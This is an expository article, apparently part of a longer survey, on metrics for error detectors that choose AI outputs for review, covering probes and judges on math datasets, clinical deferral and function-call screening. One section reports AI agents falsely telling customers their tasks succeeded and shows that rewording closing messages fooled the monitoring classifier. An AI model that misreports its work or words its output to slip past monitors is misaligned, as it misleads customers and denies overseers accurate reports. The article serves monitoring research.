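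The second detector, a probe, uses the same judging pass. Gulati and Wunder recorded the output that every attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier in the text) produced just before the verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated correct from incorrect answers in the training data, and trained a small neural network to predict correctness from those heads' outputs. For the final score, they averaged the scores of five such networks, each trained from a different random starting point. They fixed these settings in advance and used them in all six tests.

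The probe needs about 7,000 answers marked right or wrong for each model and dataset, while the judge needs none. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than from access to the activations. Gulati and Wunder also trained a detector on seven surface features of each solution, such as its length and the number of digits in it. For Llama, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.717 on GSM8K and 0.780 on MATH, against 0.697 and 0.696 for Llama's judge. Since it beat the judge without using activations, the probe's lead over the judge is weak evidence that reading activations helps. The probe scored higher than both, at 0.813 on GSM8K and 0.865 on MATH.

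### Why AUROC averages over every budget

The identity between AUROC and average error recall, stated earlier, has a short proof. The average recall over all budgets is the expected recall at a budget picked at random, and the proof replaces that random budget with a random answer.

1. Rank a very large set of answers from most to least suspicious. Pick one answer at random as the cutoff and review everything ranked above it. The cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so this is the same as picking a budget uniformly at random.
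2. Error recall is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a review. Averaged over budgets, it is therefore the chance that a random wrong answer ranks above the random cutoff.
3. The cutoff is itself a wrong answer with a probability equal to the base error rate. Of two random wrong answers, each is equally likely to rank higher, so the chance in this case is one half.
4. Otherwise the cutoff is a correct answer. The chance that a random wrong answer ranks above a random correct one is AUROC, by definition.

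Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

average error recall = (base error rate) × 1/2 + (1 − base error rate) × AUROC

In a finite test set of *N* answers, averaging over budgets of one answer, two answers and so on adds 1/(2*N*), or about 0.0004 for GSM8K.

The identity can be checked by calculating average recall for detectors A and B from the running example directly from their recall curves. With A, recall rises steadily from 0 to 50% over the first 5% of budgets, averaging 25%, and then from 50% to 100% over the rest, averaging 75%. The overall average is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.725. With B, recall rises steadily from 0 to 100% over the first 40% of budgets and stays there, so the average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80. Both averages match the earlier figures from the identity.

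This average weights every budget equally, so AUROC counts an 80% budget as heavily as a 5% one, and budgets up to 10% carry only a tenth of the weight. Suppose one detector finds ten percentage points more of the errors than another at every budget up to 10%, and the two are equal at all larger budgets. Their average recall then differs by one percentage point. At a base error rate of 8%, their AUROCs differ by only 0.011, which could easily go undetected with a test set of ordinary size.

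### Reviewing one answer in twenty

Qwen2.5 got 107 of 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong. The judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so it is unclear which ranks answers better overall. An operator with a 5% budget can review 66 answers. The probe's top 66 included 43 of the wrong answers and the judge's included 33, giving error recalls of 40.2% and 30.8%. The interval for this difference excludes zero but is wide, with the probe finding between about 2 and about 19 extra errors.

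The identity gives an average recall of 82.9% for the probe and 84.3% for the judge. The judge's small lead must therefore come from larger review budgets, which a company that can recheck only one answer in twenty will never use.

The probe also found more errors at 5% review in the other five tests, where it had the higher AUROC. The last column of the table shows the highest recall any detector could reach, which is the number of reviews divided by the number of errors.

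| Model and dataset | Base error rate | AUROC, probe | AUROC, judge | Error recall at 5% review, probe | Error recall at 5% review, judge | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879 | 0.848 | 48.7% | 26.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858 | 0.873 | 40.2% | 30.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813 | 0.697 | 22.7% | 12.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemma, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914 | 0.822 | 25.4% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
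| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888 | 0.848 | 17.0% | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865 | 0.696 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The gap in AUROC is a poor guide to the gap in recall. Llama on MATH has the largest AUROC gap, 0.169, but a recall gap of only 2.1 percentage points. Gemma on GSM8K has an AUROC gap of 0.030 and a recall gap of 22.5 points. Much of this mismatch arises because the review budget limits recall. Llama got 2,208 MATH problems wrong and the budget allowed 223 reviews, so no detector could find more than 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that limit because practically every answer it flagged was wrong, compared with 79% of those the judge flagged. Reviewers using the judge would spend about a fifth of their time confirming correct answers, so the probe is a larger improvement for them than 2.1 points of recall suggests.

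The error rate among the unreviewed answers gives yet another order. For two detectors with the same budget, the earlier formula for selective risk gives

fall in selective risk = gain in error recall × base error rate / (1 − budget)

On GSM8K, a 22.5-point gain in recall lowers Gemma's selective risk by 1.44 percentage points. A 10.7-point gain lowers Llama's by 2.01 percentage points, because Llama makes almost three times as many errors. The model with the larger gain in recall can therefore have the smaller fall in selective risk, and a company deciding which product should get the probe first would normally compare the falls in selective risk.

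The probe's advantage became less consistent as the budget grew. When 10% of answers were reviewed, it was still ahead in all six tests, but only four of the differences were statistically clear. It stayed ahead on MATH at every budget Gulati and Wunder show. On GSM8K its lead widened for Llama but shrank towards zero for Gemma and Qwen2.5, and neither of those differences was clear at 20%. An operator who runs Qwen2.5 therefore has little reason to collect thousands of labels for a probe if they can check 20% of its answers, but may have good reason to if they can check only 5%.

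Some averages reflect the choice of which answers to review better than AUROC does. Average precision is calculated by going down the ranking from the most suspicious answer, recording at each error the share of answers so far that were wrong, and averaging those shares, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The probe had the higher average precision in all six tests, including Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where it scored 0.538 against 0.419. AURC gives more weight to the answers that look safest. Moving an error from 90% coverage to 97% means a 5% review would catch it, but by the weights given earlier, this improves AURC only a seventh as much as moving an error from 10% to 17%, where the review misses it either way. For someone who can review only a small share of answers, AURC is arguably a worse choice than AUROC.

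The probe's scores are not calibrated probabilities, because Gulati and Wunder's training method repeats wrong answers to balance them against the more numerous correct ones. An operator who pays for each review would have to convert the scores to calibrated probabilities before applying Chow's rule.

### Moving the probe to another dataset

These results all come from probes tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, AUROC fell for every model in both directions, by between 0.040 and 0.270. The largest drop, from 0.865 to 0.595, was for Llama's probe trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. Llama's judge, which had no training, scored 0.696 on MATH. Across the models, the judge beat the transferred probe in five of the six cases.

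The cause is uncertain because MATH had different problems from GSM8K, and the models also ran on it at lower numerical precision and with twice the length limit for their replies. Separate runs would be needed to tell whether the new problems or the new settings were responsible. The distinction may matter little to a company, since updates often change several things together and any of them could stop a probe from working.

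Gulati and Wunder also tried to stop the probe from relying on surface features by subtracting from the activations whatever those seven features could predict. This worsened transfer from GSM8K to MATH for all three models, and Llama's corrected probe fell to 0.448, slightly worse than random. Gulati and Wunder suggest that the relation between surface features and activations differs between datasets, so a correction learned on one introduces errors on the other. The detector that used only surface features lost at most 0.030 in any transfer direction, though it was usually weaker than the judge.

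They recommend testing the probe again on labelled answers from the new setting, and using the judge where no labels exist. This is sensible, but the new test should measure how many errors the probe finds when checking the share of answers that will actually be reviewed. The transfer results are all in AUROC, and the Qwen2.5 results on GSM8K show that AUROC does not always determine which detector finds more errors at 5% review.

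### Five new attempts and a vote

Error recall counts a wrong answer as caught once someone reviews it. This is reasonable if the reviewer can always spot and correct the error. A cheaper way to recheck an answer is to have the model solve the problem five more times and release the most common answer, but this often doesn't help.

Gulati and Wunder tested rechecking by vote on GSM8K with Llama and Gemma. Applied to every problem, the vote raised Llama's accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 of its 229 wrong answers but changing 28 correct ones to wrong. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 94.2% to 95.1%, with 19 of its 77 wrong answers corrected and 7 correct ones made wrong. Even if a perfect error detector had chosen which of Gemma's answers to recheck, about three quarters of those it flagged would have stayed wrong.

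When only a tenth of the problems can get the five attempts, the detector chooses which ones. Random choice is the fair baseline, because voting on randomly chosen problems also improves accuracy on average. Compared with random choice, the probe added 2.20 percentage points of accuracy for Llama and 0.89 for Gemma. Voting on the roughly 130 problems the probe selected produced about 38 more correct answers than before for Llama and about 13 more for Gemma. The gain was about 22 when Llama's judge selected the problems, and the same 13 when Gemma's judge did.

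The probe had its largest advantage in error recall on Gemma's GSM8K answers, where it found 39 of 80 errors at 5% review and the judge found 21. In the voting experiment, the probe and the judge tied. The two results are not directly comparable, because the voting experiment used a 10% budget and a separately generated set of answers. The probe's lead on Gemma shrank at larger review budgets, which could explain part of the tie. A better detector also had very little to gain, because only 19 of the 1,319 answers had repairable errors.

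### The value of a second look

Gulati and Wunder call the effect of a second look on one answer its repair value: +1 if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 if correctness doesn't change. With a fixed budget, the best policy is to select the answers with the highest expected repair value. If *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *r* the chance that a second look repairs it if it is wrong, and *b* the chance that a second look breaks it if it is correct, then

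expected repair value = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *r* and *b* are the same for all answers, the expected repair value rises with *p*, and no ranking is better than ranking by the chance of error. If they differ between answers, the best order can change. Suppose one answer is 95% likely to be wrong, but the problem is so hard for the model that a vote would fix it only 5% of the time. Another is 40% likely to be wrong, because the model knows the method but often slips, and a vote would fix it 60% of the time. With a 5% chance of breaking a correct answer, the expected repair values are 0.045 and 0.21. An error detector would send the first answer to the vote, which would probably not fix it.

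The order reverses again when the reviewer is a capable human. A recheck by someone who can reliably solve both problems has a repair value of 0.95 for the first answer and 0.40 for the second, so the error detector ranks the two answers correctly for this reviewer. The same detector can therefore be the best choice for one kind of recheck and a poor choice for another, even though all its ranking metrics stay the same.

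The formula also shows that a second look can do harm even if it costs nothing. For Llama, *r* was 120 out of 229 and *b* was 28 out of 1,079. If those rates applied to every answer, voting would lower accuracy on any answer with less than about a 5% chance of being wrong. If each second look also costs *c*, and a wrong answer costs *L* however it came about, Chow's rule becomes

defer when *p* > (*c*/*L* + *b*) / (*r* + *b*)

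With a perfect reviewer, *r* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the threshold is the original *c*/*L*. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a second look, Llama's rates raise the threshold from 10% to 23%.

Gulati and Wunder computed how well a selector could do given advance knowledge of which answers the vote would repair. For Llama, it would reach 91.7% accuracy by selecting only 9.2% of the problems. This is higher than the accuracy from voting on every problem, because the selector would avoid the 28 answers that the vote broke. At a 10% budget, the probe achieved 26% of that selector's gain over random choice for Llama and 66% for Gemma. Part of the remaining gap arises because the probe was trained to recognize wrong answers, and more training on that task would not enable it to predict which of them a vote can fix. A team that plans to use recomputation could record which answers the vote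 repaired and train the probe on those outcomes instead.

### Human reviewers who make mistakes

Human reviewers also change correct answers to wrong ones and miss errors. The best evidence on this comes from medical screening, because hospitals record both the clinicians' readings and the later diagnosis. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) presented CoDoC, which looks at past cases where a diagnostic AI gave a similar score and estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. It defers to the clinician only when the clinician is more likely to be right. CoDoC needs records of the clinicians' past performance as well as the AI's, whereas an error detector would need only the AI's.

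On mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, CoDoC either decided on its own or deferred to the usual process, in which two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. At one setting, it correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for the usual process, and detected a similar share of cancers. Readers examined each scan an average of 0.7 times, compared with 2.1 times in the usual process.

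The tuberculosis results are more useful for choosing a detector. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh. For three of them, deferring some cases to radiologists raised the share of healthy people correctly cleared by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, with little change in the cases found. For the two strongest systems, it brought no clear improvement. To check whether a better rule might have worked, they trained a very flexible version of CoDoC on the test cases, which no real deployment could do, and even that gained almost nothing. A better detector based on the same scores would have helped those two systems little, because the radiologists were hardly ever the better choice at any score. A detector that used other information, such as the image itself, might still have found cases worth deferring.

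Deferring to a reviewer can help even when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI overall. All five tuberculosis systems were more accurate than the radiologists, yet three of them gained from deferral. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) found something similar when a small language model that classifies clinical text could pass cases to a larger one that was less accurate on the task. On one dataset, the small model deferred 7% of cases. The larger model was right on 89% of these, compared with 83.4% of all cases, so estimating the benefit from its overall accuracy would have given too low a figure.

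A more recent test with real radiologists' readings is harder to interpret. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays on which an AI and radiologists were almost equally accurate, at 92.0% and 91.9%. A system that learned to choose between them reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When it could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred. The size of that gain is uncertain because the dataset is small and Sun and colleagues had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary expert. One of the best versions saw only the name of the condition, without the image or the AI's output. It must have relied on which kind of reader was better at each condition, not on how suspicious a particular answer looked.

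Studies based on old readings assume, perhaps wrongly, that a clinician who receives a deferred case will behave like one who never had an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients in written case histories based on real hospital records. The patients had trouble breathing and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician first treated three patients without help. One group then saw all the AI's predictions for six more patients. The other group saw the same predictions, except that any a filter had marked as likely to mislead were replaced by a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician.

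On the conditions with misleading predictions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the predictions and 55% when they saw the message. The difference between 62% and 55% could be chance. The change in the kind of error is clearer. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment without AI and 42% when the AI deferred, while unnecessary treatment stayed about the same, at 40% and 41%. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to establish that the two groups differed.

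Deferral was still the right decision in that experiment. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, so even clinicians who were right 55% of the time did much better. Real filters are much less selective. An operator who assumed clinicians would be right 62% of the time would also defer a group of cases on which the AI was right 58% of the time. If deferral itself lowers the clinicians' accuracy to 55%, those deferrals make the results worse. This effect is absent from records of how clinicians read scans before the AI was introduced, so *r* and *b* are best measured with reviewers who know the system has deferred.

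Reviewers who see the AI's conclusion can also overturn correct decisions. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two human readers with an AI on mammograms from 50,000 women, and had 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that needed a further opinion. These readers overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some cancers that it had found early and that were diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next round. The combined process was about as accurate as two human readers. An evaluation of the AI's error scores alone would have counted the overruled cancers as successes.

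## Finding agent runs that wrongly report success

If an AI agent ends its run by telling a customer that their booking was changed, but the booking system shows no change, the run is a false success. An honest failure, in which the agent says it couldn't finish, is less of a problem because the customer knows to try again. A June 2026 study tested whether a simple text classifier could select false successes for human review better than a language model acting as a judge. The classifier had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on two benchmarks, while no judge exceeded 0.65 on either. The study also reported that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the strongest judge for the same number of reviews. That advantage depends heavily on how rare false successes are, and the 0.95 comes from a task that operators have little need to solve.

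### How the study labelled the runs

The study used 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench (Barres and Dong, 2025), a customer-service simulation in which a program checks whether each run achieved what the task required. The study sorted the failed runs by set phrases in the agent's closing message. Runs with a success phrase, such as "successfully" or "has been", and no admission of failure counted as false successes. Runs with only admissions of failure, such as "I cannot", counted as honest failures, and runs with both kinds of phrase or neither counted as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with these automatic labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

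False successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. This may be because the customer in the telecom simulation can also operate the system and might notice that nothing has changed. That explanation is a hypothesis in the study, which had only 15 false successes from telecom.

The labels are only as accurate as the program that checks the runs. *Veritas* (2026), which examines such checkers, identified 23 τ²-bench tasks on which an agent that does nothing receives a full score. If an agent did nothing on one of these tasks but claimed to have made a change, the run would have been labeled a true success.

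The second benchmark, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps for shopping, payments and music. Its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. The study kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", which left 1,879 failed runs. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them.

Because all these runs failed, the classifier only had to separate failures marked "success" from failures marked "fail". An operator could do that by reading the database. The operator needs to find the failures among all the runs marked "success", and the AUROC of 0.95 doesn't measure how well the classifier does that.

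The judges' AppWorld scores have a related flaw. The study asked each judge whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no every time with equal confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-4o's best score of 0.54 is therefore not evidence that it judged badly. The τ²-bench comparison is more useful because the judges had to tell false successes from true ones.

### Word counts and language-model judges

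The classifier counts the words and two-word phrases in a run and gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, a method called TF-IDF. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns the weighted counts into a score. For AppWorld, the classifier counts the agent's app calls instead of words. A larger neural network did no better than XGBoost on new τ²-bench tasks, and neither did much worse than a plain logistic regression, which reached 0.85.

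The classifier ranks runs better when the test data resembles the training data. Its AUROC on τ²-bench was 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, and 0.83 when the test tasks were new. When it trained on airline runs and scored retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.67. Logistic regression started at 0.69 in that test and improved to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A company with a new type of agent would therefore need to label some of its own runs first.

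Five language models served as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each read a run and gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict. Sonnet had the best AUROC on τ²-bench, 0.640, when the agent's closing message was removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so missing information was probably not the main problem. The judges tended to rate failure as more likely in runs where the agent admitted failing than in runs where it wrongly claimed success, which suggests that confident wording misled them.

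These models are old by late-2026 standards, and judges have done better in other tests. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on detecting agents' false claims of having completed tasks. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, depending on the agent and on how much of the run they were given. The paper's own monitor reached 0.91 to 0.93.

### False successes found per run reviewed

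The study's next analysis assumes that an operator reviews a fixed share of τ²-bench runs, starting with the most suspicious. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are false successes.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found, classifier | False successes found, judge | Precision, classifier | Precision, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
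| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% | 55% |

The two detectors can't have scored the same set of runs. If they had, and each flagged 10% of them, then finding five times as many false successes would also mean five times the precision. Yet the judge has the higher precision in that row. The base rate in each set follows from

base rate = share flagged × precision / share of false successes found

At 10% flagged, the share of runs that are false successes works out to 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier, and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect detector that flags a tenth of the runs can find only 22% of them, so the judge's 13% recall is less poor than it looks next to the classifier's 72%.

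For a fairer comparison, we can convert the judge's results into detection and false-alarm rates and apply them to a set with 7% false successes. By this rough calculation, the judge would find about 7%, 16% and 28% of them at the three budgets. The classifier would still find about seven, five and three times as many, so it keeps its advantage when false successes are rare. If 45% of runs were false successes, the classifier could find at most 1.7 times as many as the judge at a 10% budget, because the budget would allow too few reviews to find more.

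These ratios are much larger than one would expect from AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.64. AUROC reflects average error recall over all review budgets, including the largest, at which any detector finds nearly all the errors. At a base rate of 7%, average recall is 81% for the classifier and 63% for the judge, a ratio of only 1.3. At a 5% budget, the classifier finds half of the false successes, while the judge would find about 7% and random selection 5%.

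The classifier's advantage may be smaller on new tasks, where its AUROC averaged 0.83. Its results in the table imply an AUROC of at least 0.84, and about 0.91 if straight lines join the points on its ROC curve. This suggests that the table's results came from an easier test.

The study recommended using the classifier to choose which runs people should review, but not to act without human review, because half of the runs it flags at a 10% budget are false alarms. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but an automated system could respond to one by repeating a refund and paying the customer twice. Rewording can also defeat the classifier. When GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 runs that had honestly reported failure, making them confidently claim success, the classifier gave only 10 of them more than a 50% chance of being false successes.

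The study suggested checking the state of the system directly when the stakes are higher. *OpenComputer* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, while a language-model judge agreed with them on 95. An operator who can write such a check has little reason to guess the outcome from the text.

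### When false successes become rarer

At the 10% budget, the classifier detects 72% of false successes and raises a false alarm on about 5.4% of other runs. If these two rates stayed fixed while the share of false successes changed, the operator would see the following in 1,000 runs:

| Share of runs that are false successes | False successes found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144 | 43 | 77% |
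| 5% | 36 | 51 | 41% |
| 1% | 7 | 53 | 12% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because in all three cases most runs are not false successes. But the number of false successes found falls twentyfold. At 1%, a reviewer opens more than seven correct runs for each false success. A better agent can therefore make the same detector much less efficient to use.

AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares a random false success with a random other run, however many there are of each. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the common complaint that this makes AUROC misleading for rare events. They argue that it correctly measures how well a model separates two groups and was never meant to reflect the consequences of mistakes. That defense is sound, but it also means that AUROC alone,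 however high, can't show that a detector is worth using.

### Net benefit

Precision doesn't settle that question either, because 12% may be plenty if a missed false success is very expensive. Medical researchers deal with this by calculating net benefit, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. It starts from a threshold probability *t*, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would still intervene. For agent runs, it is the lowest chance of a false success at which a review is worthwhile:

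net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of cases

The fraction *t* / (1 − *t*) is the odds at the threshold. An operator with a threshold of 10% would accept nine wasted reviews to find one false success, so each false alarm cancels one ninth of the benefit of finding one. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero. A detector is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both reviewing nothing and reviewing everything.

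If the reviewer is perfect, *t* is the ratio *c*/*L* in Chow's rule, and net benefit ranks detectors in the same order as total cost. In the running example, when a missed error is ten times as bad as a review, detector A has a net benefit of 0.05 and detector B has 0.067, so B ranks first, as it did on total cost.

The next table applies the formula to the false-success figures, multiplied by 1,000 so that the unit is finds per 1,000 runs.

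| Share of runs that are false successes | Classifier, 10% threshold | Review all, 10% threshold | Classifier, 20% threshold | Review all, 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 139 | 111 | 133 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | −56 | 23 | −188 |
| 1% | 1.3 | −100 | −6.2 | −238 |

At a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 20%, the classifier is worse than no monitoring because of its original setting, not because it ranks runs poorly. At the study's 5% budget, the same classifier finds 51% of false successes with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which would raise its net benefit to about 1.4. The opposite problem arises when false successes are common and harmful. At a base rate of 20% and a threshold of 2%, reviewing everything has a net benefit of 184, compared with 143 for the classifier at its original setting.

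A model with a high AUROC can be only slightly more useful than treating every case as positive. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. Its AUROC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the malignant tumors and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman the more extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no additional unnecessary surgery. It was small because almost half of the tumors were malignant and the threshold was low.

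People often disagree about the threshold, so a decision curve plots net benefit across the whole range they consider reasonable. If one detector has the highest net benefit throughout that range, they can choose it without agreeing on a threshold. If the curves cross within the range, the choice depends on the threshold. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold at which a model does best. The threshold has to be based on the relative harm of a missed case and an unnecessary intervention.

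### Scoring only tolerable false-alarm rates

If an operator has a cap on the false-alarm rate but no agreed threshold probability, they can use partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to that cap. Dividing this area by the cap gives the average detection rate across the false-alarm rates the operator can tolerate.

With a 5% cap, this average is 51% for detector A and 7.5% for detector B, which reverses their order by ordinary AUROC. In an exploratory test, Gao found that training a monitor for partial AUROC lowered its full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at a nominal 10% false-alarm rate from 0.778 to 0.811. Gao warned against treating this as a proven training method, because a version for a 5% false-alarm rate lowered detection from 0.719 to 0.574.

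Partial AUROC still averages detection rates over every false-alarm rate up to the cap, so it can favor the wrong detector for an operator who runs at the cap. With a cap of 30%, partial AUROC divided by the cap is 58% for detector A and 45% for detector B. But at a false-alarm rate of exactly 30%, A detects 65% of errors and B detects 90%. An operator who intends to run at the cap should compare detection rates there.

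Van Calster and colleagues object to any use of partial AUROC, because the tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how common the condition is. The false-success figures support this objection. At a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, reviewers waste less than one review for each false success they find if a fifth of runs are false successes, but more than seven if one in a hundred is. The objection is weaker when a contract or regulation caps the false-alarm rate, because the operator must then obey the cap whatever the base rate.

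## Deciding whether to execute a model's function call

A language model books a flight or pays an invoice through function calling. The developer gives the model a list of functions and their parameters. The model writes a call, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount, and ordinary software executes it. If the amount is wrong, the money may be gone before anyone reads the output. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot's mistake, which a reader can notice and ignore because nothing outside the conversation has changed. An error detector can help only if it scores the call before the software executes it.

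Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, 2026) tested detectors for deciding whether to execute a function call. Some of their comparisons give different results under AUROC than under metrics that cover only the most suspicious calls, though the differences are small.

### Scores from one call or from ten

The test used 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. In 400 of them, the model has one function and needs to call it once. The other 600 are split equally among three harder tasks, in which the model must choose among functions, make several calls, or do both. Another 240 requests cannot be solved with the function provided, so any call is wrong.

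Ye and colleagues ran eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. These are small by late-2026 standards, but several of the detectors need probabilities that most leading models don't provide.

The detectors that need the least computation use the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote the call. Sequence likelihood multiplies these probabilities, and a low product gives a high error score. Other versions use only the lowest probability or an average over all tokens. Semantic entropy has the model answer the same request ten more times, groups the matching calls and measures how widely the probability is spread across the groups. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight models.

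| Task | Sequence likelihood | Least likely token | Average token | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Choice of functions, one call | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Several calls | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Choice of functions, several calls | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| All four plus unsolvable requests | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

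Semantic entropy works well for questions answered in ordinary prose, but function calls leave less room for variation. The average token probability was 0.97 for function calls, compared with 0.71 for a set of factual questions. In one example, a model wrongly added a year to a request for a sculpture's value. All its samples repeated the mistake and differed only in formatting, such as the type of quotation mark.

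The first version of semantic entropy treated differences in formatting and argument order as disagreement. Grouping calls by their structure instead raised its AUROC on the combined tasks from 0.72 to 0.74. Sequence likelihood scored higher, at 0.76, but on solvable requests the difference between the two was not statistically clear. Making the sampled calls more varied also let semantic entropy match or slightly beat sequence likelihood on these requests, though it still needed ten samples.

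### Prediction rejection ratio and normalized AURC

On the simplest task, refusing to execute the most suspicious 30% of calls raised accuracy among executed calls from just under 92% to 96%. For 400 requests, this would block roughly 20 wrong calls and 100 correct ones.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much of the possible gain over random rejection a detector achieves, up to a chosen rejection rate. Random rejection leaves the error rate among executed calls unchanged on average, while a perfect detector rejects every wrong call first. In the version that Ye and colleagues use,

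PRR = (random − detector) / (random − perfect)

where each term is the error rate among executed calls, averaged over all rejection rates up to the limit. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

Suppose two of ten calls are wrong, and a detector ranks them first and fourth in order of suspicion. With a limit of 30%, the operator rejects up to three calls:

| Calls rejected | Error rate, random | Error rate, detector | Error rate, perfect |
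|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Average | 20% | 12.6% | 3.7% |

PRR is (20 − 12.6) / (20 − 3.7) = 0.45, so the detector achieves 45% of the possible gain.

Normalized AURC makes a similar comparison over all levels of coverage, but lower is better:

normalized AURC = (AURC of detector − AURC of perfect) / (AURC of random − AURC of perfect)

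In the same example, selective risk is zero for the first six accepted calls, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. Averaging over all ten levels gives an AURC of 0.058. A perfect detector would have an AURC of 0.031 and a random one 0.20, so normalized AURC is (0.058 − 0.031) / (0.20 − 0.031) = 0.16. With no limit on the rejection rate, this version of PRR equals 1 minus normalized AURC.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) introduced the normalization because an AURC of 0.05 could mean perfect ranking for an inaccurate model or random ranking for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. The normalization is useful for averaging results across models with different error rates, but it can't change the order of two detectors that score the same outputs.

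The maximum rejection rate used to calculate PRR can change which detector scores higher. With a limit of 30%, detector A from the running example has a PRR of 0.52 and detector B has 0.34, but with a limit of 50%, A has 0.50 and B has 0.59. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies deferral by AI agents, uses the 50% limit so that very high rejection rates don't inflate the results. Like partial AUROC, PRR averages over all rejection rates up to its limit, so an operator who always rejects exactly 30% should still compare error rates at 30%, where B catches more errors than A.

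Papers also define PRR in different ways. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, replaced rejected predictions with correct ones instead of removing them. Their version equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when outputs are either right or wrong and there is no rejection limit, so in that case it ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

### Scoring only the meaningful tokens

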